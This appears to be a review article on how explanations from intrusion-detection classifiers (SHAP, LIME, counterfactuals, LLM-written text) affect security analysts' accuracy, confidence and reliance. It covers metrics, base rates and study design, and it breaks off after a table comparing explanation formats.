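# Explanations shown to analysts in intrusion detection: effects on classification accuracy and confidence

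## What analysts decide and how help is measured

An intrusion detection system (IDS) is software that monitors network or computer activity and raises an alert when something looks like an attack. Many of these systems contain a classifier, a model trained on past traffic to assign each event to a class such as "benign" or "brute-force attack" (repeated guessing of passwords). Classifiers make mistakes, so a security analyst has to decide which alerts are right. Researchers have tried to make that decision easier by adding an explanation of why the classifier made its prediction, often a list of the measurements that counted for or against a class. SHAP and LIME are the two most used methods for calculating these lists.

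An explanation could make an analyst more accurate, raise the analyst's confidence without changing accuracy, or lead the analyst to repeat the classifier's mistakes. Whether a study can distinguish these outcomes depends on its definition of a correct answer and the conditions it compares.

### From network traffic to an alert

Roden's master's thesis, *An Empirical Study of Factors Impacting Cyber Security Analyst Performance* (2019), describes two long-standing ways of detecting intrusions. Rule-based detection flags traffic that breaks an established rule, while anomaly detection, which usually uses machine learning, flags traffic that departs from the normal pattern. Roden had worked as an analyst at the University of North Carolina Wilmington, where the monitoring system raised about 100 alarms a day and marked about 10,000 "notable behaviors", and two to four of those were real security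 incidents.

A classifier for network traffic usually works on flows. A flow is one exchange between two machines, and its features are numbers that summarise it, such as its duration, the number of packets sent each way, their sizes and the gaps between them. Much modern traffic is encrypted, so the analyst often cannot read what the machines sent and has to judge from numbers like these.

*ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that suggests which groups of features an analyst should look at. In its worked example, one flow had two data packets in each direction, and the sender transmitted 77.19 packets per second. From these and a few other features, the classifier gave the flow a 0.89 probability of being benign. Adding the sizes of the data the packets carried raised the probability to 1.0, which left little for an analyst to do.

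Alert 640 from the same study is harder. The classifier predicted brute force because that class had the highest probability, 0.39, but the correct answer was background traffic, which had 0.38. Benign traffic had 0.22, and probing, which means scanning a network for weaknesses, had 0.01. Background and benign are both harmless classes, and their combined probability was 0.60, so an analyst who looked at all the probabilities had good reason to doubt the prediction.

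Analysts first triage an alert, either dismissing it or escalating it for a closer look. They work in a security operations centre (SOC), the team and tools an organisation uses to monitor and respond to attacks. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026), a survey, describes the usual division of labour. Tier 1 analysts do the triage, Tier 2 analysts investigate what Tier 1 escalates, and Tier 3 analysts hunt for threats that no alert has revealed. There tend to be more alerts than analysts have time to review. The survey cites measurements from one large SOC, where only about one in ten thousand daily alerts was linked to a true attack.

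Under that load, analysts investigate only some of the alerts they receive and miss genuine incidents. Practitioners call this alert fatigue, and *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026) reports that companies are now rapidly building AI agents to take over parts of the work. AI tools are already common in SOCs, though their use is loosely organised. In SANS Institute's *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (2026), with 444 respondents, 79% used AI or machine-learning tools and 36% had made them part of a defined workflow.

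### Right and wrong answers

Four outcomes are possible when a classifier judges an event. The counts below are invented, for 1,000 flows of which 20 are attacks.

| | Really an attack | Really harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier predicts an attack | 16 true positives | 49 false positives |
| Classifier predicts harmless | 4 false negatives | 931 true negatives |

Accuracy is the share of all predictions that are correct: (16 + 931) / 1,000, or 94.7%. Sensitivity is the share of real attacks that the classifier catches, 16 / 20, or 80%. Precision is the share of its attack predictions that are correct, 16 / 65, or about 25%. (There is also specificity, the share of harmless events that it correctly leaves alone, here 95%.)

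Accuracy is the least informative of these measures when attacks are rare. A classifier that never predicted an attack would still be 98% accurate on the same flows. Precision depends on how common attacks are. If only two in 1,000 flows were attacks, precision would drop from 25% to about 3% with the same sensitivity and specificity. The computer scientist Stefan Axelsson described this base-rate problem for intrusion detection in 2000, and Ndichu and colleagues still count it among the main causes of alert fatigue.

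The same four terms can also describe a person's decisions, which causes confusion. In ContextBuddy, as in the table above, a "false positive" is the classifier's error. Alert 640 is a false positive whatever the participant answers, and a participant who answers "background" is correct. Accuracy on false positives is therefore the share of people who caught the classifier's mistake. Other work applies the terms to the analyst's decisions. For example, Ndichu and colleagues define the false positive rate as the share of benign alerts that the analyst labels malicious.

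ContextBuddy's "alerts" also include flows that the classifier judged harmless. A deployed IDS would not raise alerts for those, so spotting a false negative in the study has no direct counterpart in ordinary triage.

### Three conditions, and the one comparison that isolates the explanation

An experiment can place people in any of three conditions. Working alone, they see the event and its features. In a prediction-only condition they also see the classifier's predicted class, perhaps with its probability. In an explanation condition they see the event, the prediction and the explanation. If *A* stands for the average accuracy of the people in a condition, then

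*A*(explanation) − *A*(alone) = [*A*(prediction only) − *A*(alone)] + [*A*(explanation) − *A*(prediction only)]

A study that compares unaided people with people who see the full display measures the combined effect of the prediction and the explanation. The explanation's own contribution is the difference between accuracy with both and accuracy with the prediction alone. Suppose people score 65% alone, 80% with the prediction, and 80% with the prediction and explanation. A study without the prediction-only group would report a 15-point gain from "explainable AI", even though the explanation added nothing to the score.

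An AI's prediction can improve accuracy even without an explanation, so a study needs a prediction-only group to measure what the explanation adds. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) cites earlier experiments on similar decision tasks in which people who saw an AI's prediction tended to be substantially more accurate than people working alone. In an exploratory analysis of its own data, 24 of 80 participants (30%) in the prediction-only condition were more accurate than the AI. The proportion was similar among participants who also read a neutral explanation, and lower among those who read explanations from the "extreme" and "low persuasion" conditions.

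Recent work on evaluation uses the same comparison. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) defines the behavioural value of an explanation as the average difference in a person's accuracy with and without it. In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) score an explanation by how well the human and the AI perform as a team. They argue that this score is meaningful only when compared with the scores of alternatives, including a control with no explanation.

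*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) did not compare separate groups but measured the same people after they saw the AI's prediction and again after they saw the explanation. When the AI was wrong, accuracy was 33.67% at both points. When the AI was right, accuracy fell from 64.81% to 62.04%. The explanation's effect did not differ to a statistically significant degree between the two cases, though the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a difference.

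ContextBuddy has no prediction-only control. Every participant saw explanations in every condition, and the display deliberately recommended no class. The experiment can compare explanations covering all the features with explanations covering selected features, but it cannot show whether either is better than no explanation.

### Reliance, confidence and trust

Over-reliance means following the classifier when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. A single wrong answer is weak evidence of either, because a participant who agrees with a mistaken prediction might have made the same mistake unaided. In some experiments, participants therefore answer before they see the prediction. Singh and colleagues note that delaying the AI's recommendation can reduce over-reliance but may cause under-reliance among experienced analysts.

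Analyst confidence is how sure analysts say they are of a decision, which is different from the probability the classifier reports. Calibration is how closely that confidence matches how often the analyst is right. Trust is an attitude towards the system as a whole. In the ContextBuddy study, participants gave their confidence from 0% to 100% for each alert, but rated trust once per condition by scoring statements such as "The AI is dependable" from 1 to 7. Someone can trust a system, doubt a particular decision and still follow the prediction, so a rise in one of these measures does not show that the others rose.

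### What the mix of alerts does to the score

Apart from explanations, the share of alerts that are false also influences an analyst's results. Layman and Roden (2023) tested this in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*. They recruited 52 volunteers at the University of North Carolina Wilmington in autumn 2019 and analysed data from 51, excluding one who failed an attention check. Few had professional experience. In the thesis, Roden classed 38 of the 52 as novices and found two with a background in cyber security.

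The participants played junior analysts doing triage on "impossible travel" alerts, which an IDS raises when one account logs in from two cities too quickly for anyone to have made the journey. *Cry Wolf* (Roden and Layman, 2020) describes the alerts. In its example of a true alarm, the logins came from Seattle and Moscow 1.75 hours apart, both through ordinary telecom providers, with a 0% likelihood that the user was on a virtual private network (VPN), which can make a person appear to be elsewhere. In a false alarm, the logins came from Miami and London 0.90 hours apart, but the Miami ones came through a mobile carrier. A phone abroad may still route through its home country, so the traveller was probably in London for both logins.

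A "Security Playbook" covered such considerations and gave typical travel times. For each alert, participants decided whether to escalate it or answered "I don't know", then rated their confidence on a five-point scale. They saw no classifier probabilities or explanations and did not learn during the task how reliable the IDS was. In one group, 50% of the alerts were false; in the other, 86% were. Sensitivity and precision in this experiment describe the participants' decisions.

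| | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Participants analysed | 25 | 26 |
| True and false alarms shown | 25 and 25 | 7 and 43 |
| Share of decisions correct (mean) | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Sensitivity (median) | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Precision (median) | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Minutes on task (median) | 13.44 | 18.76 |
| Confidence, out of 5 (mean) | 3.84 | 3.84 |

The differences in precision and time were statistically significant, but the difference in sensitivity was not. Layman and Roden suggest psychological reasons for the fall in precision. For instance, the group with more true alarms may have learned better what one looks like, and a participant in the other group admitted to escalating doubtful cases to avoid missing a threat.

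The higher share of false alarms explains most of the fall in precision, though, without any change in how analysts judged them. The 50% group's averages imply that its members escalated about 78% of true alarms and 28% of false ones. At those rates, analysts given 7 true alarms and 43 false ones would escalate about 5.5 of the true and 12 of the false, for a precision of 0.31. The 86% group's observed median was 0.33. If anything, that group was slightly better at dismissing any given false alarm, but it had many more to dismiss.

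The other results need some caution. Roden's thesis analysed the same sessions with a different answer key, under which the high-false-alarm group had seen two true alarms and 48 false ones. That group's mean sensitivity was higher than the other group's under the thesis key (0.98 against 0.84) but lower under the published key (0.69 against 0.78). The direction of the difference depends on how a handful of alerts are categorised, so this comparison cannot settle whether false alarms make people miss attacks.

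The time difference is also doubtful because of how participants were assigned to groups. The thesis reports that a whole class of 20 students went into the 50% group by mistake, while most of the individual volunteers, who worked more slowly, ended up in the other group.

People with similar habits, the same share of correct answers and the same confidence can still have high or low precision depending on the alerts they receive. Similarly, the results of experiments on explanations depend on how often the classifier is right. ContextBuddy's participants judged four alerts per condition, one for each of the four outcomes, so the classifier was wrong half the time. Suppose an explanation raises analysts' accuracy by 20 points when the classifier is wrong and lowers it by 5 points when the classifier is right. It would raise overall accuracy by 7.5 points on a test set like ContextBuddy's,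 but lower it by 2.5 points in a SOC whose classifier is right nine times in ten.

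## How an explanation of an alert is calculated

Most explanations in intrusion detection are feature attributions, which give each input feature of one event a signed number. The number is positive if the feature pushed the classifier towards a class and negative if it pushed the classifier away from it. SHAP and LIME both produce such numbers for a trained classifier, but they calculate them differently, and the numbers don't mean quite the same thing.

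### SHAP

In 1953, Lloyd Shapley proposed a fair way to divide a payout among players who earned it together. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) applied the idea to classifiers. The features are the players, and the payout is the difference between the prediction for an event and a baseline, which is the prediction when no feature is known.

Take an invented classifier with two features, A and B.

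| Features known | Attack probability |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 |
| A only | 0.40 |
| B only | 0.30 |
| Both | 0.90 |

If feature A becomes known first, it raises the probability from the baseline of 0.10 to 0.40, a gain of 0.30. If feature B is already known, A raises the probability from 0.30 to 0.90, a gain of 0.60. There is no reason to prefer either order, so SHAP averages the two gains and attributes 0.45 to A. B adds 0.20 when it comes first and 0.50 when it comes second, so its attribution is 0.35. The two attributions sum to 0.80, which equals the prediction of 0.90 minus the baseline of 0.10.

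For *n* features, the attribution of feature *i* is

φ(*i*) = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

Here *S* runs over every set of features that leaves out *i*, |*S*| is the number of features in the set, and *v*(*S*) is the prediction when only those features are known. The fraction with factorials is the share of all orderings in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. With two features, both fractions are 1/2. Each extra feature doubles the number of predictions needed. Ten features need 1,024 predictions, and the 77 features of CICIDS2017, a popular intrusion dataset, would need about 10²³. Software therefore estimates the values by sampling or uses shortcuts for particular kinds of model.

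Lundberg and Lee proved that only Shapley values have the sum property and two other reasonable properties: a missing feature gets an attribution of zero, and a feature's attribution never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. This is a strong argument for SHAP, but it leaves many questions unanswered.

The attributions don't show how features combine. In the example, A alone adds 0.30 and B alone adds 0.20, but together they add 0.80, and SHAP splits the extra 0.30 equally between them. Another classifier might give probabilities of 0.10 with neither feature, 0.55 with A alone, 0.45 with B alone and 0.90 with both. It has no such interaction, but its attributions are also 0.45 and 0.35. Without A, the original classifier's probability drops to 0.30 and the other's only to 0.45, so an analyst cannot tell from the attributions whether the alert would have appeared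 without A. To find out, the analyst needs a counterfactual explanation, which states what would have to differ in the event for the prediction to change.

The word "known" also needs a definition, because a classifier normally requires a value for every feature. The usual method keeps A's real value, fills in B from a background sample of other flows, and averages the resulting predictions. This treats the features as independent, which they aren't in network traffic. El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* that both SHAP and LIME can run the classifier on flows that break the rules of network protocols. For example, a flow might have a mean packet size above its maximum, or have TCP-only flags while using another protocol. The classifier's behaviour on impossible flows then affects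 the explanation of a real one.

One remedy is to fill in only values that fit the known ones, and *HiFi-XAI* proposes a method of this kind. However, this can credit a feature that the classifier ignores. Suppose features A and B always rise together and the classifier uses only A, which moves the probability from 0.10 to 0.90. Filling in values independently gives A 0.80 and B nothing. Filling in values that fit the known ones gives each 0.40, because knowing B reveals A. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) note that the two approaches agree only when the features are independent, and conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions.

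The baseline matters just as much. Suppose the background sample in the two-feature example contained far more attacks, so that the four probabilities became 0.50, 0.60, 0.80 and 0.90. A would then get 0.10 and B 0.30, so B would now be the leading feature even though the classifier, the flow and the prediction are unchanged. A SHAP value is always relative to its background sample, so an analyst who doesn't know the background is missing part of the explanation.

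### One alert, several sets of attributions

A classifier with several classes calculates a probability for each, and each probability has its own attributions. The probabilities below come from alert 640 in the ContextBuddy study, but the baselines and attributions are invented for a classifier with only two features.

| Class | Baseline | Packet rate | Payload size | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
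| Brute force | 0.10 | +0.24 | +0.05 | 0.39 |
| Background | 0.30 | −0.06 | +0.14 | 0.38 |
| Benign | 0.50 | −0.14 | −0.14 | 0.22 |
| Probing | 0.10 | −0.04 | −0.05 | 0.01 |

Each row adds up to its probability. Each attribution column adds up to zero because the four probabilities always total one, so a feature can only shift probability between classes.

A display that explained only the predicted class would list payload size as evidence for brute force, at +0.05. That is true, but payload size supports background traffic almost three times as strongly, and background was the right answer. To see why brute force narrowly won, an analyst needs both rows. (Many tools attribute the classifier's raw score instead of the probability. The amounts are then not in probability points, and the columns need not cancel.)

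### LIME, and why it can disagree with SHAP

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME a year before SHAP. A classifier may be very complicated overall and still behave almost like a straight line for small changes around one event. LIME estimates that line in four steps:

1. Create many variations of the event, often thousands, by changing its feature values at random.
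2. Run the classifier on each variation.
3. Give each variation a weight that shrinks with its distance *D* from the real event, by the formula exp(−*D*²/σ²). If the width σ is 1, a variation at distance 0.5 has a weight of 0.78 and one at distance 2 has a weight of 0.02.
4. Fit a linear model to the weighted predictions, usually with a cap on the number of features. Its coefficients are the explanation.

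Like SHAP, LIME explains each class separately. Because the variations are random, a second run can give a different list. The fit can also be poor if the classifier's output is highly nonlinear near the event. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest estimating the quality of the fit and showing it to the user.

LIME estimates how small changes to an event would affect the model's output, while SHAP divides the difference between the output for the event and a baseline output among the features. For example, the attack probability might rise with the packet rate up to 500 packets per second and then stay at 0.95. For a flow at 5,000 packets per second, small changes make no difference, so LIME with a narrow neighbourhood gives the packet rate a coefficient near zero. SHAP compares the flow with ordinary traffic and attributes a large share of the difference in probability to the packet rate. Both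 results are correct because the methods measure different things. The methods also differ in how they weight samples. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's usual weighting does not produce Shapley values, but that the same kind of regression does with a different weighting.

Explanation methods can differ more when features overlap. Dietz, Schleicher and colleagues (2025), in *I Choose You*, compare features that duplicate each other exactly to the radius and diameter of a circle. If a classifier has both, one explanation may list the radius and another the diameter, and both explanations are valid.

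Explanations of the same intrusion data often disagree about which feature matters most. *Agree to Disagree* (Dietz, Hajizadeh et al., 2024) tested 18 combinations of five classifiers and six attribution methods on three datasets. For one randomly chosen flow, 11 of the 18 ranked the SYN flag, which marks the opening of a connection, as the most influential feature. On one of the neural networks, though, SHAP ranked the FIN flag (which marks the closing of one) first, while LIME ranked the "type of service" field first. Across 1,000 random samples, many combinations did not reliably agree even on the top feature. The classifiers were accurate, so bad predictions did not cause the disagreement.

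*I Choose You* tested removing overlapping features before training. Cutting CICIDS2017 from about 70 features to 10 raised the agreement between SHAP and LIME only slightly in most cases, and sometimes made the classifier worse. A related study, *Irreconcilable differences?*, got larger gains by transforming the features into uncorrelated ones. The usefulness of the transformed features varied with the classifier and the data, and they are harder to interpret, which undermines the purpose of an explanation.

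### Faithfulness

When explanations disagree, researchers try to judge which is better by measuring faithfulness, meaning how well an explanation matches what the classifier computed. A common test replaces some features with a neutral value, records how far the prediction falls, and checks whether replacing features with larger attributions causes larger falls. In the two-feature example, removing A lowers the probability by 0.60 and removing B by 0.50, which matches the order of the attributions. The score is a correlation, so 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

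The test has the same weakness as the explanations, since its replacement values can create impossible flows. El-Mahmoud and colleagues compared standard attribution methods with versions designed to account for protocol rules, on four datasets. LIME's faithfulness score changed sign in five of 12 comparisons. For a neural network, LIME's average score fell from 0.28 to −0.07, while SHAP's fell only from 0.63 to 0.62. These results do not prove that LIME became less faithful, because the modified LIME also drew its variations differently, and the study did not measure how often the replacements in the faithfulness test broke the protocol rules. They do show that a method's score can depend heavily on technical choices that an analyst never sees.

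### What an attribution leaves open

Even a perfectly faithful attribution describes only the classifier. It does not show whether the prediction is right, because the attribution values add up in the same way for wrong predictions as for correct ones.

A feature can have a high attribution without causing attacks. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a text classifier to separate posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it was 94% accurate on held-out posts. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which has nothing to do with atheism but appeared in 22% of the training examples, almost always in the atheism class. An intrusion classifier can learn similar coincidences, such as the addresses that attackers happened to use in the training data. *Agree to Disagree* left out addresses and ports for that reason. An explanation can expose such a problem, but only to a reader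 who knows that the feature shouldn't matter.

An attribution, such as a SHAP value of +0.45 for packet rate, also does not show whether the attack succeeded, which account to lock or whether to disconnect the server. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026) states more generally that SHAP and LIME describe associations inside a fitted model and do not by themselves establish causal relevance, correct meaning or analyst trust. Readers may still infer more from attributions than they contain.

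### From flow statistics to analysts' terms

An attribution lists the classifier's input features by the names the classifier uses. In *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Security Enhancement* (2026), the influential features SHAP identified included "srv_serror_rate" and "dst_host_srv_serror_rate". The first is the share of recent connections to the same service that failed at the opening step. An analyst would think of a possible SYN flood, in which an attacker opens many connections without completing them, and would want to know which machine sent them and whether the service was still running. Getting from the statistic to those questions takes expertise and time, and a more readable layout doesn't explain what the numbers mean.

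*xNIDS* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a semantic gap between a detector's results and interpretations that people can act on. It adds that network operators are unwilling to respond based on a detection alone because errors are so damaging.

*Explaining Intrusion Alert Decisions of Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Kumar and Thing, 2026) presents EXP-SEC, a framework for explaining alerts in three stages. First, a forensic module isolates the packets or flow that probably caused the alert. An explanation module then scores features in groups, which can overlap and differ in importance. For example, mean outgoing packet size could belong to both a packet-size group and an outgoing-traffic group. Finally, a mapping module translates the scores into terms from the analyst's field.

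EXP-SEC did better than xNIDS on measures of how useful the feature groups were, and about the same on standard measures such as stability. These measures assess the explanation, not the analyst's decision. The translation stage also adds a risk that the sentence on the screen is wrong even when the attributions are faithful. For example, the mapping module might turn a pattern of failed connections into "SYN flood" when the real cause was a broken server.

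### A comparison with features that analysts named

Most of these studies use public benchmark data, but *Evaluating Explainable AI for Deep Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection System Alert Classification* (Kalakoti, Vaarandi and colleagues, 2025) used real alerts, collected over 60 days in early 2022 at the SOC of Tallinn University of Technology in Estonia. The alerts came from Suricata, a rule-based IDS. People had labelled groups of similar alerts as "important" or "irrelevant", and the researchers trained an LSTM, a neural network with a form of memory, to predict these labels for alerts that Suricata had already raised.

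The researchers selected 10,000 important and 10,000 irrelevant alert groups and kept 4,000 of the 20,000 for testing. The classifier labeled 3,985 of the test groups correctly (99.6%). It marked 14 irrelevant groups as important and missed one important group. If only 1% of groups were important instead of half, and the error rates stayed the same, about 41% of the groups it marked as important would be irrelevant.

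The researchers then explained 2,000 predictions with SHAP, LIME and two methods for neural networks, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT. Integrated Gradients adds up the network's sensitivity to each feature along a straight path from a baseline to the event. DeepLIFT compares the network's internal activity for the event with its activity for a reference input and traces the difference back to the features. SOC analysts at the university had named five features they considered important for judging an alert, including how often its rule fired per day and whether a clustering program had marked it as an outlier. The last column below is the share of those five features that appeared among an explanation's top five.

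| Method | Faithfulness correlation | Change under small input changes (lower is better) | Overlap with analysts' features |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| SHAP | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.47 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.76 | 0.0008 | 0.68 |

DeepLIFT scored highest on all three. On average, its top five contained 3.4 of the analysts' features, against 2.4 for SHAP. A random list drawn from the roughly 40 features would contain fewer than one, so chance does not explain the overlap. The study also measured the share of total attribution that fell on the analysts' features, but this measure is much less informative. Its formula divides by a sum of positive and negative numbers, which can come close to zero, and DeepLIFT's average of 0.78 had a standard deviation of 25.

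Kalakoti and colleagues conclude that the alignment with the analysts' features validates the explanation methods. The alignment is reasonable evidence that the classifier used sensible information, but some of it may result from how the alerts were labelled. If the labellers relied on the same five features, a classifier trained on their labels would learn to rely on them too.

The overlap does not show that analysts decide better with the explanations, because no analyst judged alerts both with and without them. There is also good reason to doubt that overlap would predict the result of such a test. Analysts who already check these five features learn little from a list that repeats them. The list may also look much the same for the 14 false alarms as for the correct predictions, because the overlap measure ignores the direction in which a feature pushed the prediction. A program that printed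 the analysts' five features for every alert, without using the classifier, would get the maximum score of 1.0.

The measure can even penalise a useful explanation. If the classifier marked an alert as important because of an irrelevant port number, a faithful explanation would rank the port number first and receive a lower score, even though it would show the analyst why to overrule the classifier.

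## How explanations are laid out on the analyst's screen

A screen can show an analyst the same attributions as a chart, a sentence or a set of controls, and each format makes some facts easier to notice than others. Alert 640 from the ContextBuddy study is a good test case because the classifier narrowly misclassified background traffic as brute force. The table shows how this alert might look in six formats. All details except the probabilities are illustrative, and the attributions come from the two-feature example in the previous section.

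| Format | What the analyst would see for alert 640 |
|---|---|
| Signed feature bars | Brute force: packet rate +0.24, payload size +0.05. Background: packet rate −0.06, payload size +0.14. Positive bars point right and negative bars point left. |
| Classifier probability | Brute force 39%, background 38%, benign 22%, probing 1% |
| Written reasons | "The sender transmitted packets at a high rate. Password guessing often produces such traffic. This is probably a brute-force attack." |
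| Counterfactual with slider | "With a payload of 440 bytes instead of 400, the prediction would have been background traffic." A slider lets the analyst try other sizes. |
| Highlighted text | A login log from the same machine, with the words "failed password" in colour |
| Layered display | "Brute force 39%", with a button that opens the written reasons |

### Bars and probabilities

Singh and colleagues drew bars showing the evidence for and against every class, but did not recommend one. They put the mean, median and mode of each feature in past alerts beside the bars. The bars can show that the packet rate pushed the classifier towards brute force, but an analyst needs the past values to see whether the rate was unusual. These statistics did not come from the classifier, so participants could also use them to check its explanation.

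A probability is quicker to read. Across the 12 alerts in that study, the highest probability was at least 0.96 whenever the classifier was right and at most 0.56 whenever it was wrong. Anyone who doubted every prediction below 0.60 would have caught all six mistakes. But the researchers deliberately chose alerts with this pattern, and classifiers can also be confidently wrong. *More Questions than Answers?* (Suh, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that shows how likely a source-code file is to contain machine learning. The paper's example screen shows a probability of 87.4% for a file named "uses_np_no_ml.py", which presumably contained none.

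Even with an accurate probability of attack, an analyst deciding whether to escalate an alert has to weigh the harm of a missed attack against that of a false alarm. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) assumes that a missed attack is ten times as harmful as a false alarm. If *p* is the probability of an attack, closing the alert then has an expected loss of 10*p*, and escalating it has an expected loss of 1 − *p*. Escalating has the lower expected loss whenever *p* is above 1/11, or about 0.09. The probabilities of the attack classes for alert 640 add up to 0.40, so under this assumption an analyst should escalate it even though the flow is probably harmless.

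Chowdhury and Tanvir propose a screen that uses this threshold to recommend a decision and also shows an uncertainty label and a corrected probability. The correction aims to ensure that about 40% of alerts given a probability of 0.40 are real attacks. In a simulation with one classifier, their screen's rule missed 2,286 attacks, compared with 23,693 for a rule that escalated alerts at a threshold of 0.5, but false alarms rose from 12,959 to 20,396. The simulated analysts followed a fixed rule for each screen, so these numbers measure the effect of the thresholds, not how people would respond. An experiment with 40 people was planned but had not yet been run.

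### Counterfactuals and highlighted text

The counterfactual for alert 640 gives the analyst good reason to doubt the prediction, because only 40 extra bytes would change it from brute force to background traffic. A slider lets the analyst look for other values at which the prediction changes, but moving one feature at a time can create impossible flows, as SHAP and LIME can. For example, changing only the packet rate creates an impossible flow, because the rate must equal the number of packets divided by the duration.

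Real counterfactuals often change many more features than the one in the table. Galwaduge and Samarabandu (2025), in *Tabular Diffusion based Actionable Counterfactual Explanations for Network Intrusion Detection*, compared several ways of generating them on three intrusion datasets. The faster of their two methods changed an average of about 18 of 34 features on the first dataset, 16 of 32 on the second and 31 of 49 on the third. An older method, DiCE, changed fewer than four features on the third dataset but took about 36 seconds, compared with half a second for theirs. On the second dataset, DiCE found a working counterfactual for only 4% of attacks.

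Some of the results are also physically impossible. In one example, Galwaduge and Samarabandu list five counterfactuals for a two-packet flow. Two of them have one outgoing packet and 77,926 bytes of outgoing data, but a maximum packet size of zero. Galwaduge and Samarabandu did not test any of these explanations on analysts, who would have to work out which of the many changes mattered and which were artefacts.

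Highlighting suits scripts, emails and logs better than flow statistics, so the table uses a hypothetical login log. Suh and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory used SHAP and LIME to highlight words in Python files, hoping that two methods would be more reliable than one. Sometimes SHAP marked a word as strong evidence for the prediction while LIME marked it as strong evidence against, which confused users. Some analysts also expected the explanations to retrain the classifier and correct its mistakes.

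The highlights did have some value. One user asked whether the classifier should rely on words like "def" and "print", which are common in all kinds of Python code. But these are impressions from demonstrations, and Suh and colleagues had not yet run a formal evaluation.

### Written reasons

A written explanation can add knowledge that the classifier lacks, such as the fact that password guessing tends to produce many packets. It can also leave out something important. Each sentence in the table's example is defensible, but the example omits the fact that background traffic was almost tied with brute force.

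*Explaining Tree Model Decisions in Natural Language for Network Intrusion Detection* (Ziems, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested whether better writing helps people understand a decision tree, a classifier that reaches a prediction by comparing one feature after another with a threshold. A simple template turned each comparison into a sentence, and GPT-4 wrote a fuller explanation with background knowledge. Ten readers, half with a background in machine learning and half in security, answered questions such as whether the prediction would have changed if a feature had been much smaller. They averaged 17.3 out of 25 with GPT-4's explanations and 12.4 with the template's. This is evidence of better understanding, but the readers did not have to decide whether any prediction was right. The two experts in *ExAI5G* (2026), who gave moderate to high ratings to written explanations of attacks on 5G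 networks, did not have to decide this either.

A language model can also produce a fluent explanation that has little to do with the classifier. In *Can LLMs Explain AI?*, a Brazilian study published in September 2026, Freitas, Rodrigues and colleagues trained classifiers on three intrusion datasets. They asked GPT-5 and a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, which features had most influenced the predictions. The prompts described the classifier and its features and included 50 rows of data and 50 rows of predictions. They did not at first include SHAP or LIME results, so the language models had no direct information about how much weight the classifier gave each feature.

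On one dataset, both models overrated the user agent, the text with which a browser or other program identifies itself. GPT-OSS-20B ranked it among the top three features for all three classes and GPT-5 for two of them, although its SHAP importance was near zero, meaning the classifier had barely used it. An analyst could easily believe these explanations, since attack tools sometimes have unusual user agents.

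Freitas and colleagues measured agreement as the share of a language model's top three features that were also in the top three of SHAP or LIME. GPT-5 averaged 0.67 and GPT-OSS-20B 0.33, including on the dataset with the user agent. Those scores are worse than they look, because that dataset had only six features, and three picked at random would average 0.5. The researchers report that adding SHAP and LIME results to the prompts improved agreement substantially, but they give no scores. Some improvement was almost guaranteed, since the prompts then contained the reference answer.

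In the second part of the study, 38 people compared SHAP and LIME charts with text that the language models had written from SHAP and LIME results. Only six of them had advanced knowledge of cybersecurity.

| | SHAP and LIME charts | GPT-5 text | GPT-OSS-20B text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred format | 3 (7.9%) | 22 (57.9%) | 13 (34.2%) |
| Easy to understand | 14 | 25 | 20 |
| Technically adequate | 21 | 19 | 23 |

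Readers clearly preferred text, but this is not evidence that text leads to better decisions, because nobody in the study judged an alert. The researchers also left the ungrounded explanations out of this part because they had already found them unreliable, so it is unknown whether readers would have noticed the mistake about the user agent or liked that text just as much.

### Layered displays and Rajhans's experiment

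A layered display shows the basics first and more detail on request. *Progressive Disclosure* (2018) recommended this old principle of interface design for explanations of intelligent systems, partly because people in conversation explain themselves only when the situation calls for it. It also spares users explanations they don't want. However, an analyst may never open the second layer. If the first layer for alert 640 showed only "brute force 39%", that analyst would miss the near-tie, which would be visible if the layer showed the top two classes.

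The most direct comparison of explanation formats for security alerts is in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025), a conference paper posted online in January 2026. The 24 participants were 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students with a background in IT security. Each participant classified 16 alerts as real threats, benign anomalies or false positives. They saw four alerts in each of four formats, and the order of the formats varied. The screen showed an AI recommendation and details such as the addresses involved, related events and a risk score for the machine. Two senior SOC analysts had checked the correct answers in advance.

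The confidence display used bars and colours to show the AI's probability, and hovering over it showed how the probability would shift if the data were different. The written reasons went from an observation to a conclusion in two or three sentences. The counterfactual panels described how a different condition would have changed the result, for example that the alert would have had a lower priority if the source address had not been on a list of known threats. Some of these panels had sliders. The hybrid display started with a confidence bar and had a button that opened written reasons.

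| | Confidence display | Written reasons | Counterfactual | Layered hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 65% | 71% | 78% | 82% |
| Seconds per alert | 18.4 | 16.7 | 21.2 | 19.1 |
| Workload, out of 100 | 37.5 | 42.1 | 58.3 | 49.6 |
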